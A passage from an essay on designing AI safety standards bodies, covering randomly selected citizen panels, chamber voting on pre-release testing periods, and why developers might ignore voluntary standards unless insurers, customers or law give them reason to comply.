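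The European committee JTC 21 is so much less open than this that Galvagna had difficulty finding its experts to interview. A commenter on O'Keefe and colleagues' post suggested that participants publish their submissions to standards bodies so that others could examine them. This would not require a body to change its rules, but the participants with the most to hide would be the least likely to publish.

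### Citizens chosen at random

A body could also choose members of the public by lot, give them time to question developers and evaluators, and ask how much delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk. Random selection makes it hard for a campaign to pack the panel. In a country of 50 million adults, a campaign with 10,000 committed supporters might outnumber everyone else in an open online vote. If the body instead drew 100 names from a reliable register, the chance of drawing even one of those supporters would be about 2%.

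That protection weakens when most people decline. If 5 per cent of the people invited agreed to take part but every invited campaign supporter did, the campaign could expect about 0.4 of a seat. This is still very little, but people with strong opinions or plenty of free time would be overrepresented in the same way, and there may be millions of them. A panel of 100 can also be unrepresentative by chance. If the public is evenly divided on a question, more than a third of such panels will split 55 to 45 or more unevenly.

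The organisers would still choose the questions and the speakers. If developers were the only people who could say what a longer test would cost, they could mislead a panel as easily as a committee.

Bachmann and colleagues mention "alignment assemblies", deliberative exercises on AI that the Collective Intelligence Project has tested. Anthropic and OpenAI have also consulted members of the public, but kept the final decision themselves.

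A panel could have more influence by choosing the starting point for the two chambers. If it chose 60 days, the standard would stay at 60, because the developers would block an increase and the other stakeholders would block a cut. The chambers would change the panel's choice only if it was below 20 or above 90. Experts could first give the panel estimates of what tests of different lengths would miss. This combination seems the most promising for an AI safety standard, since it leaves the central question of value to people who weren't recruited for their opinions. However, it is untested, and 60 days is 40 more than a majority of the developers would accept.

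### What if developers ignore the standard?

A developer can refuse to follow a voluntary standard even if the developers' chamber approved it. In the example, that chamber supports 20 days by two votes to one, but developer A, which voted against, has 63 per cent of the three developers' combined budget.

The most advanced developers may be the hardest to influence. The commenter on O'Keefe and colleagues' post, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, argued that standards mostly spread good practices from leading companies to the rest of the industry. They can raise the minimum level of safety, but they have much less effect on companies already above that level. François and colleagues add that where regulation is absent or unsettled, reputational risk is often a key reason for companies to adopt safety measures.

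Suppose developer A's ideal is 10 days of testing, each extra day costs it $1 million, and refusing to follow the standard would do $6 million of damage to its reputation. A would accept a standard of up to 16 days but ignore one of 20. If B and C test for their ideal 20 and 30 days in either case, a 16-day standard produces more testing than a 20-day one, because A gives evaluators 16 days instead of 10. But the body can't verify A's costs, and A has an incentive to claim that it would refuse anything above 10 days.

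Outside pressure could make the higher standard work. If insurers or large customers insisted on compliance, and losing them would cost A another $5 million, A would accept up to 21 days. Governments can go further by writing private standards into law by reference, which O'Keefe and colleagues say American lawmakers often do. The European Union offers a milder incentive by presuming that a company following an approved standard obeys the law.

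Legal backing would also give developer A a stronger reason to set up the one shell company it needs to manipulate the vote, because the developer could no longer ignore a result it disliked.
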